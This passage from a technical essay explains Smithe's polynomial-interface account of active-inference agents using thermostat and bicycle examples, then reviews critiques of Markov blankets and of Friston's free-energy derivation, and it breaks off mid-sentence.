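The forward function $\varphi_1$ turns inner outputs into outer outputs. The backward function $\varphi^\sharp$ computes the inner input from the outer input and the inner output, which makes feedback possible. To make the lens a thermostat, let $\varphi_1$ turn the lamp red when the reading is cold and green when it is warm, and let $\varphi^\sharp$ send "heat" to the room if the reading is cold and the switch is on, and "idle" otherwise. If the room starts out freezing with the switch on, the heater runs for two steps, and after that the room alternates between cosy and chilly while the lamp alternates between green and red.

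The rewired machine has the same states as before, with a new output map and a new update map:

$$s \mapsto \varphi_1(\vartheta_o(s)), \qquad (s, j) \mapsto \vartheta^u\big(s,\ \varphi^\sharp(\vartheta_o(s), j)\big)$$

The thermostat lens refers to readings and switch positions but not to freezing, chilly or cosy, so it also works for the simulation with a thousand temperatures. It works for the painted box too, although the lamp then always stays red.

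A systems theory generalises this by assigning to each interface all the systems of some kind that fit it, and to each wiring a procedure for rewiring those systems. Mathematicians write it as a functor $\mathsf{Sys} : \mathbf{Int} \to \mathbf{Cat}$. Being a functor means that wiring the room into the hallway and then the hallway into the house must give the same machine as wiring the room into the house in one step. Moore machines form one systems theory, and machines with random updates form another.

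Systems can also be combined side by side. Two rooms, each with the interface $(O, I)$, together have the interface $(O \times O,\ I \times I)$, which has four joint outputs and four joint inputs. But a machine on the joint interface can't always be split into two separate machines. If the door between the rooms is open, for example, heating one also warms the other, so the pair has to be treated as a single machine. Smithe's definition allows for this, because he requires only that systems can be combined, not that every combined system can be split.

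Systems can also be connected by sharing variables instead of through inputs and outputs. For example, two springs joined at a point share a position, which isn't an output of either spring. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) covers both systems that share variables and Moore machines in one framework.

### Interfaces that depend on what the system is doing

A pair of sets permits the same inputs at all times, so it does not suit a person who can close their eyes. A polynomial interface does. It consists of a set $p(1)$ of configurations, which are the possible outputs, and for each configuration $i$ a set $p[i]$ of the inputs that the system can then receive:

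$$p = \sum_{i \in p(1)} y^{p[i]}$$

Suppose that open eyes can register red, green or blue, while shut eyes register only light or dark. The interface is then $y^3 + y^2$, with one term for each configuration and an exponent equal to the number of inputs available in that configuration. An ordinary pair $(O, I)$ becomes $O y^I$, with the same exponent for every output, so the room's interface is $2y^2$.

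As in school algebra, we can substitute a set of states $S$ for $y$. The result $p(S)$ is the set of all ways to choose a configuration and a next state for each input it permits. A machine has to specify both in each of its states, so a machine on $p$ is a function $S \to p(S)$. For a machine with two states, the eye interface gives $2^3 + 2^2 = 12$ ways to specify what the machine does in any one state.

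Computer languages also fit this pattern. Smithe writes the interface of a simple calculator as

$$\{+, \times\}\,y^2 + \{-\}\,y + \mathbb{R}$$

because addition and multiplication take two arguments, negation takes one and a constant takes none. An artificial agent that uses the calculator can have an interface derived from this polynomial, which rules out asking the calculator to add a single number.

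In an earlier paper, *Compositional Active Inference II*, St Clere Smithe (2022) describes a system as inhabiting its boundary, which it might reconfigure by vibrating tissue to make a sound. An interface has no dynamics until we put a system on it, whereas sensory and active states in the free-energy picture are variables with their own equations of motion.

### An agent as a model and its controller

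Smithe uses these pieces to define an agent with interface $p$ and state space $S$ as a generative model on $p$ with states $S$, together with a controller. The controller is a Moore machine on the dual interface $[p, y]$ whose states are probability distributions over $S$.

It is easy to get the directions backwards here. The interface $p$ belongs to the generative model, which imitates the world, so its outputs are observations and its inputs are actions. The controller receives observations and selects actions. For the heater, $O = \{\text{cold}, \text{warm}\}$ is the set of observations, $A = \{\text{heat}, \text{idle}\}$ is the set of actions, and $p = O y^A$. The dual interface works out as

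$$[O y^A,\ y] = A^O\, y^O$$

The exponent $O$ means that the controller receives an observation, and the coefficient $A^O$ means that it outputs a function from observations to actions, in effect a rule for what to do next. With two observations (cold and warm) and two actions (heat and idle), there are four such rules: always heat, always idle, heat when cold and idle when warm, or idle when cold and heat when warm.

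The $y$ in $[p, y]$ is the trivial interface, with only one possible output and one possible input, so no information can pass through it. Plugging the controller into the generative model gives a system on this interface, which can run without outside input. The agent runs this system to predict what its actions would lead to.

A generative model in Smithe's sense is a Moore machine with random updates and a deterministic output map. A modeller who wants an unreliable thermometer can include the reading in the state and make it random there. In the invented example below, the thermometer is reliable but coarse. Each cell of the table lists the probabilities, under the agent's model, that the room will next be freezing, chilly or cosy.

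| Current state | Reading | After "heat" | After "idle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Cold | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chilly | Cold | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 |
| Cosy | Warm | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 |

Suppose the controller currently assigns probability 0.1 to freezing, 0.3 to chilly and 0.6 to cosy. The thermometer then shows cold. This rules out cosy, and Bayes' rule divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, which gives 0.25 for freezing and 0.75 for chilly.

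To select an action, the controller predicts the result of each one. After "heat", the probability of cosy is $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$, since a freezing room cannot become cosy in one step. After "idle", it is zero. In active inference, the controller should choose the action with the lowest expected free energy, which has two parts. The first is the ambiguity of future observations, which is zero here because each state has only one possible reading. The second is the KL divergence between the predicted and preferred distributions of readings. Suppose the agent's preferred distribution gives a warm reading a probability of 0.9.

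| Action | Freezing | Chilly | Cosy | Predicted chance of a warm reading | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Idle | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

The controller therefore selects "heat" and stores the first row as its new belief. If the thermometer had shown warm, the controller would have assigned probability 1 to the room being cosy. Idling would predict a warm reading with probability 0.9, which is exactly the preferred probability, giving an expected free energy of zero, compared with 0.11 for heating. So at this belief the controller outputs the rule "heat when cold and idle when warm", the same rule we earlier built into the thermostat by hand.

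Nothing so far has involved the real room. Active inference distinguishes the generative model, which is part of the agent, from the generative process, which produces the observations and receives the actions. The controller can connect to any system with interface $p$, including a machine that represents the real room. If the real heater is broken, the controller can still connect, but its beliefs will be wrong, and it will keep predicting a fair chance of warmth while its readings stay cold.

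Smithe shows that his definition has the same ingredients as a standard active-inference agent. The generative model supplies the transitions and observations, and the controller has one map of the right type for Bayesian inference and another of the right type for choosing actions. But having the right type is a weak requirement. The map that updates beliefs only has to take a distribution and an observation and return a distribution, so a map that ignores the observation and returns the old distribution qualifies. A controller that always idles and never revises its beliefs is therefore an agent under the definition as written. In the heater example, we added the preference for warmth, Bayes' rule and the minimisation of expected free energy ourselves, as Smithe intends a modeller to do.

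### Agents made of other agents

The strongest argument for interfaces is probably that they let us build agents out of other agents. Suppose a house has a bedroom and a living room, each with a heating agent like the one above. A manager combines them into one agent for the whole house, whose observations are "comfortable" and "uncomfortable" and whose actions are "boost" and "save".

In Smithe's scheme, the manager is an agent whose interface has an inner side, where the two room agents connect, and an outer side, which belongs to the house. The manager has its own states and beliefs. Its generative model predicts whether the house will be comfortable from the readings that the room agents predict. The manager also translates the house's action into an action for each room. If the house's action is "save", for instance, the manager might send "heat" to the bedroom and "idle" to the living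 room.

Since each agent is a pair, the connections between levels come in pairs too.

| Part of the agent | From the rooms up to the manager | From the manager down to the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | The readings that each room's model predicts | An action for each room's model |
| Controller | The action that each room's controller selects | An observation for each room's controller |

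The state of the combined agent combines the states of each room and the manager. If each room has three possible states and the manager has two, there are $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ joint states. The interface of the whole house still has just two observations and two actions. Smithe says that the inner wiring is hidden within this "generalized Markov blanket". The bedroom agent can be replaced with a different one that has the same interface without changing the wiring of the house. Hiding the wiring in this sense does not settle whether inside and outside are conditionally independent.

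Friston's theory also has blankets within blankets, but somebody has to identify a blanket among the physical variables at every level. Here, the interface of the house follows from the type of the manager, and the rules of composition determine how everything inside connects. Smithe thinks software could in principle do this automatically for any number of levels. *Polynomial Life* applies the same idea to a corporation, whose generative model one could build from models of its employees.

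The scheme also appears to include deep active inference as a special case. In that method, an agent has a stack of generative models, and each level's predictions act as control inputs to the level below. Smithe represents the stack as a chain of agents, each connected to the next, but leaves the detailed check to the reader.

### Getting on a bicycle

Smithe's motivating problem is a person who gets on a bicycle. The problem arises because most active-inference models are partially observable Markov decision problems, in which an agent that cannot fully observe its world has fixed lists of possible actions and observations. A modeller could handle one bicycle by listing from the start everything that the person might do or feel, on foot or riding. But the list would then permit pedalling on foot, and the model would have to learn, or be given a rule, that this makes no sense. The modeller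 would also have to start again when the person bought a car.

Smithe instead lets the wiring change. For any two interfaces $q$ and $r$, the internal hom $[q, r]$ is an interface whose outputs are the possible wirings of $q$ into $r$. A system on $[q, r]$ outputs a wiring in each state, so the way the inner system connects to the outside changes as that state changes. The controller's interface $[p, y]$ is the special case in which the outside is trivial.

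Smithe does not work through the bicycle example, so this small version is invented. The person has two outputs (pushing with the legs and swinging a leg over) and two inputs (feeling steady and feeling wobbly). The outer interface has three outputs (moving 0, 1 or 5 metres) and two inputs (a smooth road and a rough one). The wiring system has two states.

| State of the wiring | Pushing with the legs | Swinging a leg over | On a smooth road | On a rough road |
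|---|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | Moves 1 metre | Moves 0 metres | Feels steady | Feels steady |
| Riding | Moves 5 metres | Moves 0 metres | Feels steady | Feels wobbly |

The wiring system receives the person's latest output and the condition of the road, and it switches state whenever the person swings a leg over the bicycle. The person's own interface never changes. The legs can make the same movements as before, and the sense of balance registers the same two feelings, but pushing now has a different effect and the road affects the body in a different way. This seems a natural description of getting on a bicycle.

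*Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (Spivak, 2026) uses systems on the internal hom to describe connections that adapt, such as springs whose stiffness depends on how far they stretch. Spivak shows that one diagram of particles joined by springs gives a discrete wave equation if each particle stores its position and momentum, and a discrete heat equation if it stores only its position. Applied to a neural network, the position-only construction gives gradient descent, the ordinary training algorithm. These systems compile to explicit state machines that a computer can run. They involve no beliefs or free energy, so they support Smithe's mathematics but don't test his account of agents.

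In the invented example, the wiring changes according to a fixed rule. Smithe's second proposal, the meta-agent, is for an agent that chooses to change its own structure. Its generative model predicts a structure (an interface, a set of states and a generative model on them) and the observations that an agent with that structure should expect. Its actions change the structure and can affect the interface, the model or both. Smithe suggests that, by minimising free energy, such an agent might find the structure that best explains what it observes, but he presents this as something "one might imagine" and gives no result to support it.

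Changes of structure also make some plans invalid. In ordinary active inference, every action is available at every moment, so any sequence of actions counts as a plan. With polynomial interfaces, each action has to be available in the situation that the previous one leads to. A plan to pedal the bicycle before mounting it is therefore invalid, and a type checker could reject it before the agent moved. Smithe hopes that such checks will make artificial agents safer. They will catch plans that make no sense, but not a plan to mount the bicycle and pedal off a cliff. The modeller has to rule that out through the agent's goals or constraints, and Smithe only outlines a logic for doing so.

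### How far the work has got

*Structured Active Inference* is an extended abstract with long appendices, and it reports no experiments or simulations. Smithe describes it as an announcement of work in progress and says a full paper "will follow soon". Searches of preprint servers and the web in October 2026 found neither the full paper nor an implementation, but they did not cover Smithe's own website. So far, the evidence for the approach is that its definitions fit together and that familiar models appear as special cases. Nobody seems to have shown that it produces a better model of any animal, person or machine.

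*AutoBayes* (2025) revises some of Smithe's earlier definitions for combining statistical models because the originals do not combine as well as they should. This suggests some caution about the parts of the newer framework that he has only sketched. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) connects active inference with the theory of state machines, and it too begins with an agent that already interacts with an environment.

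The closest thing to working software is *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a single-author preprint about a different kind of agent. It uses polynomial interfaces to connect software agents based on large language models, and supplies a reference implementation with 1,813 tests. Banu acknowledges that typing rules guarantee only structural properties, such as whether components fit together. How well the combination behaves is an empirical question, and Banu reports mostly good results with one negative case.

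### What the modeller still has to fix

Even when the wiring can change, the declared interfaces limit which wirings are possible. In the bicycle example, the forward function assigns one of three movements to each of the person's two outputs, so there are $3^2 = 9$ possible forward functions. The backward function assigns one of two feelings to each of the four combinations of output and road, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible backward functions. Together they give $9 \times 16 = 144$ possible wirings. The system could switch among all of them, but if the bicycle has a bell that the rider can ring with a thumb, none of these wirings can include it.

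A meta-agent could in principle switch to an interface that includes the bell. But then the modeller has to specify which structures the meta-agent considers likely and how it searches among an unlimited number of them. Smithe's sketch specifies neither.

The definition of an agent also restricts what can vary. For any polynomial $p$, Smithe's formula for the dual interface gives

$$[p, y] = \Big(\prod_{i \in p(1)} p[i]\Big)\, y^{p(1)}$$

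The exponent is the whole set $p(1)$, whatever the controller is currently doing. Since the outputs of $p$ are observations, the controller must accept any observation at any time, and only the available actions can vary. In the example with the eyes, by contrast, closing them changed what the person could observe. To model an agent that closes its eyes without a meta-agent, the modeller has to include "eyes shut and dark" among the observations from the start. That observation can then have its own set of actions, which might include opening the eyes but not reading a book.

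For the heater, we had to supply the readings, the actions, the three states of the room, the transition probabilities and the preference for warmth. An agent could learn some of these, such as the probabilities. But it could not learn from the thermometer that the room was full of smoke, because neither of the thermometer's two readings distinguishes smoke from clear air.

The modeller also decides which physical thing the interface belongs to. The controller could be a chip in the thermostat or a person turning a dial, and the calculation would be the same. We drew the boundary so that the heater was outside the agent and "heat" was a signal sent to the heater. Another modeller might count the heater as part of the agent. The action would then be warm air flowing into the room, and the model would need a different interface, although nothing in the house had changed.

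## Treating every boundary as the modeller's choice

Anyone who models the heated room has to decide whether the heater belongs to the agent. Some philosophers think that Markov blankets require the same kind of decision. A blanket is a pattern of conditional independence among the variables of a model, and its definition does not make it the edge of a physical thing. On this view, the modeller puts the bacterium into Friston's derivation by choosing the variables, deciding which interactions to count and picking which variables to call internal, rather than discovering it in the equations of motion.

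Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue for this view by separating two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A Pearl blanket is a tool of inference, used to identify which variables to consult and which to ignore when estimating another variable. Its user may be a scientist who models a bacterium, or the bacterium itself if it has a model of its surroundings. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues compare Pearl blankets to the contour lines on a map and Friston blankets to mountains and rivers.

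The comparison does not imply that every choice is equally good. A cartographer can draw contours every 10 metres or every 50, but cannot choose how steep the hill is. Similarly, a Pearl blanket might help a scientist find a real feature of a cell without being that feature.

Proponents of the free-energy principle have often moved from using Markov blankets to describe a model to treating them as real boundaries of a system. Micah Allen and Friston wrote in 2018 that a system's existence depends on conserving its "boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Ramstead, Kirchhoff, Constant and Friston wrote in 2019 that their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "are ontological". Bruineberg and colleagues reply that cells are physical and the variables of a model are abstract, so someone has to justify the mapping between them.

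They trace the confusion to Friston's primordial soup simulation, where he used a matrix of interactions between particles to draw conclusions about how real living things form. The matrix records only electrochemical influences, although the particles also push and pull each other mechanically. A different threshold for what counts as an interaction would have produced a different matrix.

### The hammer in the blanket

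Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon, motor neurons in the patient's spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, through a command from the brain to the same neurons, and another person can move the leg by kicking it. The network has these arrows:

- doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons → leg movement
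- patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons
- another person's kick → leg movement

If the motor command is the internal variable, then by Pearl's rule its blanket contains its cause (the patient's intention), its effect (the spinal neurons) and the hammer, which is the other direct cause of that effect.

The hammer has to be there for the same reason that the toxin had to be in the sugar's blanket. Suppose a hammer strike and a motor command occur independently, each on one occasion in ten, and the neurons fire whenever either occurs. If the neurons fire, the probability of a motor command is $0.1/0.19 \approx 0.53$. If an observer then learns that the hammer struck, it drops to 0.1.

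Friston's 2013 procedure classifies a blanket variable as sensory if an external variable influences it, and as active otherwise. It gives odd results when applied to the knee.

| Internal variable | Sensory states | Active states |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command | Hammer | Patient's intention, spinal neurons |
| Spinal neurons | Hammer, motor command | Leg movement, another person's kick |

In the first row, the doctor's hammer is part of the patient's sensory boundary, and in the second, a stranger's kick is one of the patient's own active states. The coupling condition does not help, because it forbids internal and external variables from driving the same blanket variable. The command and the hammer both drive the spinal neurons, so the hammer cannot be external if the command is internal.

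A defender could fairly object that the network is too crude. The hammer stretches a muscle, and a sensory nerve carries the signal from there to the spinal cord. If we add that nerve to the network, it replaces the hammer in the motor command's blanket, and the hammer is correctly placed outside the patient.

But we moved the blanket by changing the model, while the patient stayed the same. Adding more detail would move it again. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Michael Anderson, who sees no place to stop adding detail before the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate. The network at each level of detail has its own blanket, so we cannot use conditional independence to decide which network shows the patient's real boundary.

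Scientists usually choose between such networks by comparing how well they predict the data, with a penalty for complexity. The result depends on which data they collected and what they wanted to know. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore see a problem for realists about Friston blankets. A realist needs a principled reason to start from one model rather than another, and once the realist has that reason, the blanket may add little.

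Requiring that the blanket enclose something that minimises free energy does not help much, because researchers have described even the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed, in this way. Bruineberg and colleagues think that treating blankets as useful fictions is safer but less interesting.

### Two blankets or one?

The journal published 35 commentaries with the paper. Several defenders of the free-energy principle denied that there are two kinds of blanket. Ramstead held that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same mathematical object in different modelling contexts. Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff accused the critics of a "literalist fallacy". In their view, a scientist can believe that a blanket picks out a real boundary without believing that the physical world literally contains Markov blankets.

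The philosopher Wanja Wiese offered a more useful defence by granting, for the sake of argument, that the principle cannot derive the boundary. He argued that many theories of mind assume a boundary between a system and its environment, and that none of them derives it from neutral premises either. He values the idea that internal states can encode probabilities about external ones, and seems willing to give up the boundary claim if he can keep that idea.

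In other commentaries, Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono asked whether Markov blankets are already present in a system or whether the modeller adds them. Danielle Williams argued that anyone who says a physical system has a blanket must explain how its physical parts implement the formal model. Several technical commentaries also questioned whether realistic systems would have the required independence and coupling.

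Daniel Yon and Philip Corlett suggest that an animal might be the modeller. They propose that people and other animals build a "cognitive blanket", a set of beliefs about what they can and cannot control, and test it by acting and watching what happens. Such a boundary could be wrong. They speculate that a disordered blanket might explain why some patients with psychosis deny controlling actions they performed. Their proposal is testable, but it concerns what animals believe about their boundaries, not where those boundaries are.

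In their response, Bruineberg and colleagues insist that the two blankets differ. A Pearl blanket requires only conditional independence, while a Friston blanket also requires a steady state and a particular pattern of coupling. For example, in a process whose next state depends only on its present state, the present is a Pearl blanket between the past and the future. Friston himself says this is not a blanket of the steady-state density. Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that one can doubt Friston blankets and still be a realist about science in general.

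They accept that one commentator's version of the knee example is more correct than theirs, but they stand by the example's lesson about the hammer. Their most persuasive point is that if the experimenter has to pick the internal states before looking for the blanket, the experimenter cannot use the blanket to find the boundary. This also counts against the path-based version, which begins with a partition too.

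### The Markov blanket trick

Vicente Raja and colleagues made a related criticism in *The Markov blanket trick* (2021). The trick, as Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, summarises it, is that once the steady-state density of a system contains a blanket, anyone can describe the system as inferring the causes of its sensations. He paraphrases their argument in three steps:

1. If the free-energy principle can describe a system, that system must have a Markov blanket.
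2. Some interesting systems do not have Markov blankets.
3. Therefore, the free-energy principle cannot describe those systems.

Ramstead agrees that the argument is valid and accepts the first premise, but thinks the second is false. He cites a proof by Sakthivadivel that the probability of finding a blanket between subsets of a system approaches one as the number of dimensions increases. Ramstead applies this to "essentially all systems", but the title of Sakthivadivel's paper mentions only sparsely coupled ones.

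The blankets in the proof are also weaker than the original kind. Ramstead calls them soft blankets because they do not completely seal the inside off from the outside. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a strict blanket, and it tends to zero as the system grows. Ramstead hopes that soft blankets will help with things whose boundaries keep changing, such as candle flames. In 2013, Friston used a candle flame as his example of something that could not have a blanket, so he would presumably have accepted the second premise then.

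Whether the reply works depends on what "Markov blanket" means in each step. If it means a strict blanket, the proof does not refute the second premise, since an index close to zero is not zero. If a soft blanket is enough, the second premise may well be false for large systems, but then the first premise needs an argument showing that approximate independence is enough for the description in terms of inference, and how large the errors can be.

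If Markov blankets occur almost everywhere in large systems, finding one around a bacterium does not distinguish the bacterium from an arbitrary drop of sugar water. Something else has to explain why we care about the bacterium's blanket and not the others.

Ramstead also concedes a point that helps his opponents. Raja and colleagues complained about the labels "internal" and "external", and he suggests reading them as "tracking" and "tracked". When a brain monitors its own body, the states it tracks are inside the organism but external to the brain's internal states. Which states count as external therefore depends on which tracker the modeller is asking about.

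### Map and territory

Critics also accuse Friston's school of confusing the map with the territory. They say that scientists describe a system as if it made inferences and then mistake the description for a fact about the system. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) argue in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that this accusation is itself a fallacy.

The theory distinguishes two models: the scientist's generative model, which is the joint density $p(\eta, b, \mu)$ over the whole system, and the belief $q(\eta)$ that the internal states encode. The scientist is therefore modelling a system whose internal states themselves act like a model of what is outside. A bacterium's internal states only have to track the statistics of its surroundings, so the bacterium doesn't have to calculate anything.

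Their second reason comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which says to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what you know. If all you know about a die is that its average roll is 3.5, you should give each face a probability of one sixth. Reversing the sign of the free energy gives

$$-F = H[q] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\ln p(\eta \mid b, \mu)\big] + \ln p(b, \mu)$$

where $H[q]$ is the entropy of the belief and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average under it. The last term does not depend on $q$. Minimising free energy therefore amounts to making $q$ as spread out as possible, with a penalty for giving weight to external states that are improbable given the blanket and internal states. Ramstead and colleagues conclude that the free-energy description is the best possible model of a system given what the modeller knows, so the distinction between map and territory becomes less useful.

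The first reason is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theory implies that bacteria literally reason. But neither reason addresses the complaint about blankets, which is that the modeller chose the partition. The formula above contains $\eta$, $b$ and $\mu$, so someone must label the variables before maximising the entropy. If a modeller mistakenly counts a layer of sugar water as part of the cell, the method will give the best model for that partition.

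Ramstead and colleagues accept much of this. They say that there can be no map without a partition, and that a model of a specific system depends mostly on the constraints researchers supply. They agree that real reification occurs when scientists mistake their own model for the true one. They even write that what modellers call systems or particles reflects what modellers can observe and identify as persistent, which someone who thinks every boundary is a choice could accept.

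### The variables come first

All these arguments start from a joint distribution over a list of variables. Another objection is that the partition is already there once someone has written down such a distribution and assumed that it stays fixed.

Water and nutrients constantly cross the bacterium's membrane. If the variables are the positions of individual molecules, a water molecule that is inside now may soon be outside, so no fixed set of variables stays internal and there is no lasting partition to find. If the variables are quantities such as the concentration of sugar in the cytoplasm, they stay internal while molecules come and go. But the modeller must already know where the cytoplasm is to define them, and so identifies the cell when choosing the variables.

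The rules connecting the variables must also stay fixed, at least over the interval the model describes. A model of a cell that divides or makes a new kind of receptor needs variables that were not on the original list.

Every model holds something fixed, and a bacterium changes little in a second, so a physicist could fairly defend the model as a description. But that description does not explain why the bacterium has these parts and keeps making them. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) cites the philosopher Kathryn Nave for the similar point that free-energy models may describe a system usefully but cannot by themselves identify which systems produce their own boundaries.

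López-Díaz and Gershenson base their theory on that production. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates the constraints it needs to continue existing while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings. A cell, for example, makes enzymes that help build the membrane that keeps those enzymes together. A flame has a recognisable shape but does not make or repair what sustains it as a cell does. To be an agent, an autonomous system must also use its internal organisation to adjust how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen.

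They still use probabilistic networks, but the joint distribution is "not fixed once and for all" and depends on context, materials and earlier interactions. Markov blankets and active inference remain as "derived modeling tools". A scientist might draw a blanket around a cell after learning how it maintains itself, but the blanket would not be the reason for calling the cell an agent.

### Testing a boundary

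López-Díaz and Gershenson also have the investigator declare a boundary at the start, along with the phenomenon of interest, the scale and the time period, but they treat the boundary as a hypothesis. The investigator maps which processes produce or repair which parts, disrupts a part to see whether the phenomenon changes as predicted, and checks whether the system restores the part without outside help. The investigator then repeats the analysis with other plausible boundaries and timescales.

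One of their proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, shows why the repetition matters. It concerns "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into useful effects:

$$\mathrm{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\, \chi_{\text{internal}}(i)\, \chi_{\text{functional}}(i)}{\sum_i W_i}$$

The weight $W_i$ reflects how important interpreter $i$ is to the system's survival. The first $\chi$ is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains the interpreter, and the second is 1 if disrupting the interpreter disrupts its function. Each is 0 otherwise.

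Suppose a bacterium depends on two working signalling proteins. It makes one itself, with weight 0.6, and a laboratory pump supplies the other, with weight 0.4, so its index is 0.6. If the investigator counts the pump and the equipment that makes the second protein as part of the system, the index rises to 1. The investigator therefore cannot simply pick the boundary with the highest index, because a large enough boundary will include the source of almost anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson present their measures as a first step and report no experiments with them.

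A declared interface raises the same problem, because the modeller chooses it too. Smithe does not claim to have found the bacterium's inputs and outputs in the equations of motion, so nobody can accuse him of mistaking a model for a physical boundary. But anyone who claimed that a real cell *has* the interface would need to give the account of implementation that Williams demands for blankets.

Even a modeller who makes no such claim needs some reason to prefer one interface to another, and free energy alone cannot provide it. Suppose one thermostat has a thermometer with two readings and another has a broken thermometer that always shows the same reading. The second thermostat's observations are perfectly predictable, so their surprisal is $-\ln 1 = 0$, the lowest possible value, but they provide no information about the room.

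To compare interfaces fairly, a modeller needs to test the models on the same data. For example, a model that treats the heater as part of the agent and one that treats it as part of the environment could both be made to predict a record of the room's temperature and the heater's electricity use. The modeller would still have chosen what to record, but the results could show that one of the boundaries was a poor choice.

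## Does a blanket follow from the physics, and inference from the blanket?

Even if we accept a modeller's choice of variables and their division into external, sensory, active and internal states, Friston's argument still has to derive a Markov blanket from the equations of motion, and inference from the blanket. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) checked the 2013 version of the argument and concluded that several of its steps fail. They add that their objections do not affect approaches that assume an agent from the start.

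Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied in the same journal six months later with *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*. They call all the observations interesting and some correct, but hold that none undermines the principle. The preprint (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) makes a few bolder claims that the published version leaves out.

Biehl and colleagues examine six steps of the 2013 argument, in this order:

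- Write the motion of the whole system in terms of its steady-state density, as $f = (Q - \Gamma)\nabla\Im$.
- Write the motion of the internal and active states using only their own gradients of surprisal.
- Replace surprisal with variational free energy (the free energy lemma).
- Infer that the divergence between belief and posterior has no gradient.
- Infer that the belief and the posterior are equal.
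- Interpret this equality as Bayesian inference.

They object least to the first step, which they think is sound but needs restrictive assumptions, such as Gaussian noise with no memory. The preprint of the reply objected that the decomposition also works for nonlinear systems. The published reply drops that remark and instead assumes that $Q$ and $\Gamma$ vary slowly enough to be treated as constant. A referee had asked for this assumption to be stated explicitly.

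### Coupling without a blanket

The coupling condition restricts the equations of motion, and the blanket condition restricts the steady-state density. Biehl and colleagues' first observation is that neither implies the other. Their counterexample is a linear system, $\dot x = Mx + \text{noise}$, with

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & -\tfrac23 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ -\tfrac23 & -1 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & -1 & -\tfrac23 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & -\tfrac23 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

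The variables are ordered $\eta, s, a, \mu$, and each row lists what drives one variable. The only zeros are those the coupling condition requires, and all permitted links have the same strength. The noise is independent across variables, with $\Gamma$ equal to the identity matrix.

The steady-state density of such a system is Gaussian. Its covariance $\Sigma$ solves $M\Sigma + \Sigma M^{\mathsf T} = -2\Gamma$, and inverting $\Sigma$ gives the precision matrix:

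$$\Pi = \frac{1}{255}\begin{bmatrix} 236 & 127 & 93 & -36 \\ 127 & 274 & 206 & 93 \\ 93 & 206 & 274 & 127 \\ -36 & 93 & 127 & 236 \end{bmatrix}$$

(The paper prints the third entry of the first row as $-31/85$. It should be $+31/85$, which is $93/255$, because only the positive sign agrees with the density that the paper itself gives.)

For a blanket, the entry that links $\eta$ and $\mu$ would have to be zero, but it is $-36/255$, or $-12/85$. The correlation between inside and outside, given the blanket, is therefore

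$$\frac{-\Pi_{\eta\mu}}{\sqrt{\Pi_{\eta\eta}\Pi_{\mu\mu}}} = \frac{36}{236} \approx 0.15$$

Without conditioning on the blanket, the correlation between inside and outside is 0.44, so the blanket accounts for most of their relationship, but not all of it.

The rest arises because the sugar and the chemistry are both still affected by what the receptor and the flagella were doing a moment ago, which can't be fully determined from the blanket's present state.

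Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, a comment on a later critique, derive the exact relation between the two conditions for Gaussian densities. For four single variables with $\Gamma$ equal to the identity, if internal states do not drive external ones, then

$$\Pi_{\eta\mu} = Q_{\eta s}\Pi_{s\mu} + Q_{\eta a}\Pi_{a\mu} + Q_{\eta\mu}\Pi_{\mu\mu}$$

In the counterexample, $Q_{\eta s} = 1/8$, $Q_{\eta a} = -3/8$ and $Q_{\eta\mu} = 0$, so the right-hand side is $-36/255$, as expected. Solenoidal flow therefore accounts for all of the remaining dependence. If $Q$ were zero, the coupling condition would guarantee a blanket.

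A blanket without the coupling condition is even easier to construct. Da Costa and colleagues' example with one external, one blanket and one internal variable has a density that satisfies the blanket condition. Now add circulation between $\eta$ and $\mu$, with $Q_{\eta\mu} = 1$ and $\Gamma$ again equal to the identity. The density does not change, because solenoidal flow runs along its contours, but the equations of motion become

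$$\dot\eta = -2\eta + 2\mu + \text{noise}, \qquad \dot\mu = -2\eta - 2b - 2\mu + \text{noise}$$

The inside and the outside are independent given the blanket, even though they now drive each other directly and the blanket variable does not drive the outside.

Friston and colleagues agree that neither condition implies the other, but reply that the principle applies only where both hold. They acknowledge that early papers did not make this explicit, and find much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission". This is a fair answer, but a substantial concession about the boundary claim. The 2013 claim was that short-range forces make Markov blankets almost inevitable. Those forces might account for the missing couplings, but the blanket now needs a further assumption about circulation.

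### Removing the circulation

The simplest such assumption is that no solenoidal flow links different groups of states. Biehl and colleagues call this Condition 3, and Friston's 2013 equations depend on it. Together with the coupling condition, it guarantees a blanket, but it also removes some of the links that make the blanket useful to an agent.

With no circulation between groups, the influence of any group $v$ on another group $u$ is

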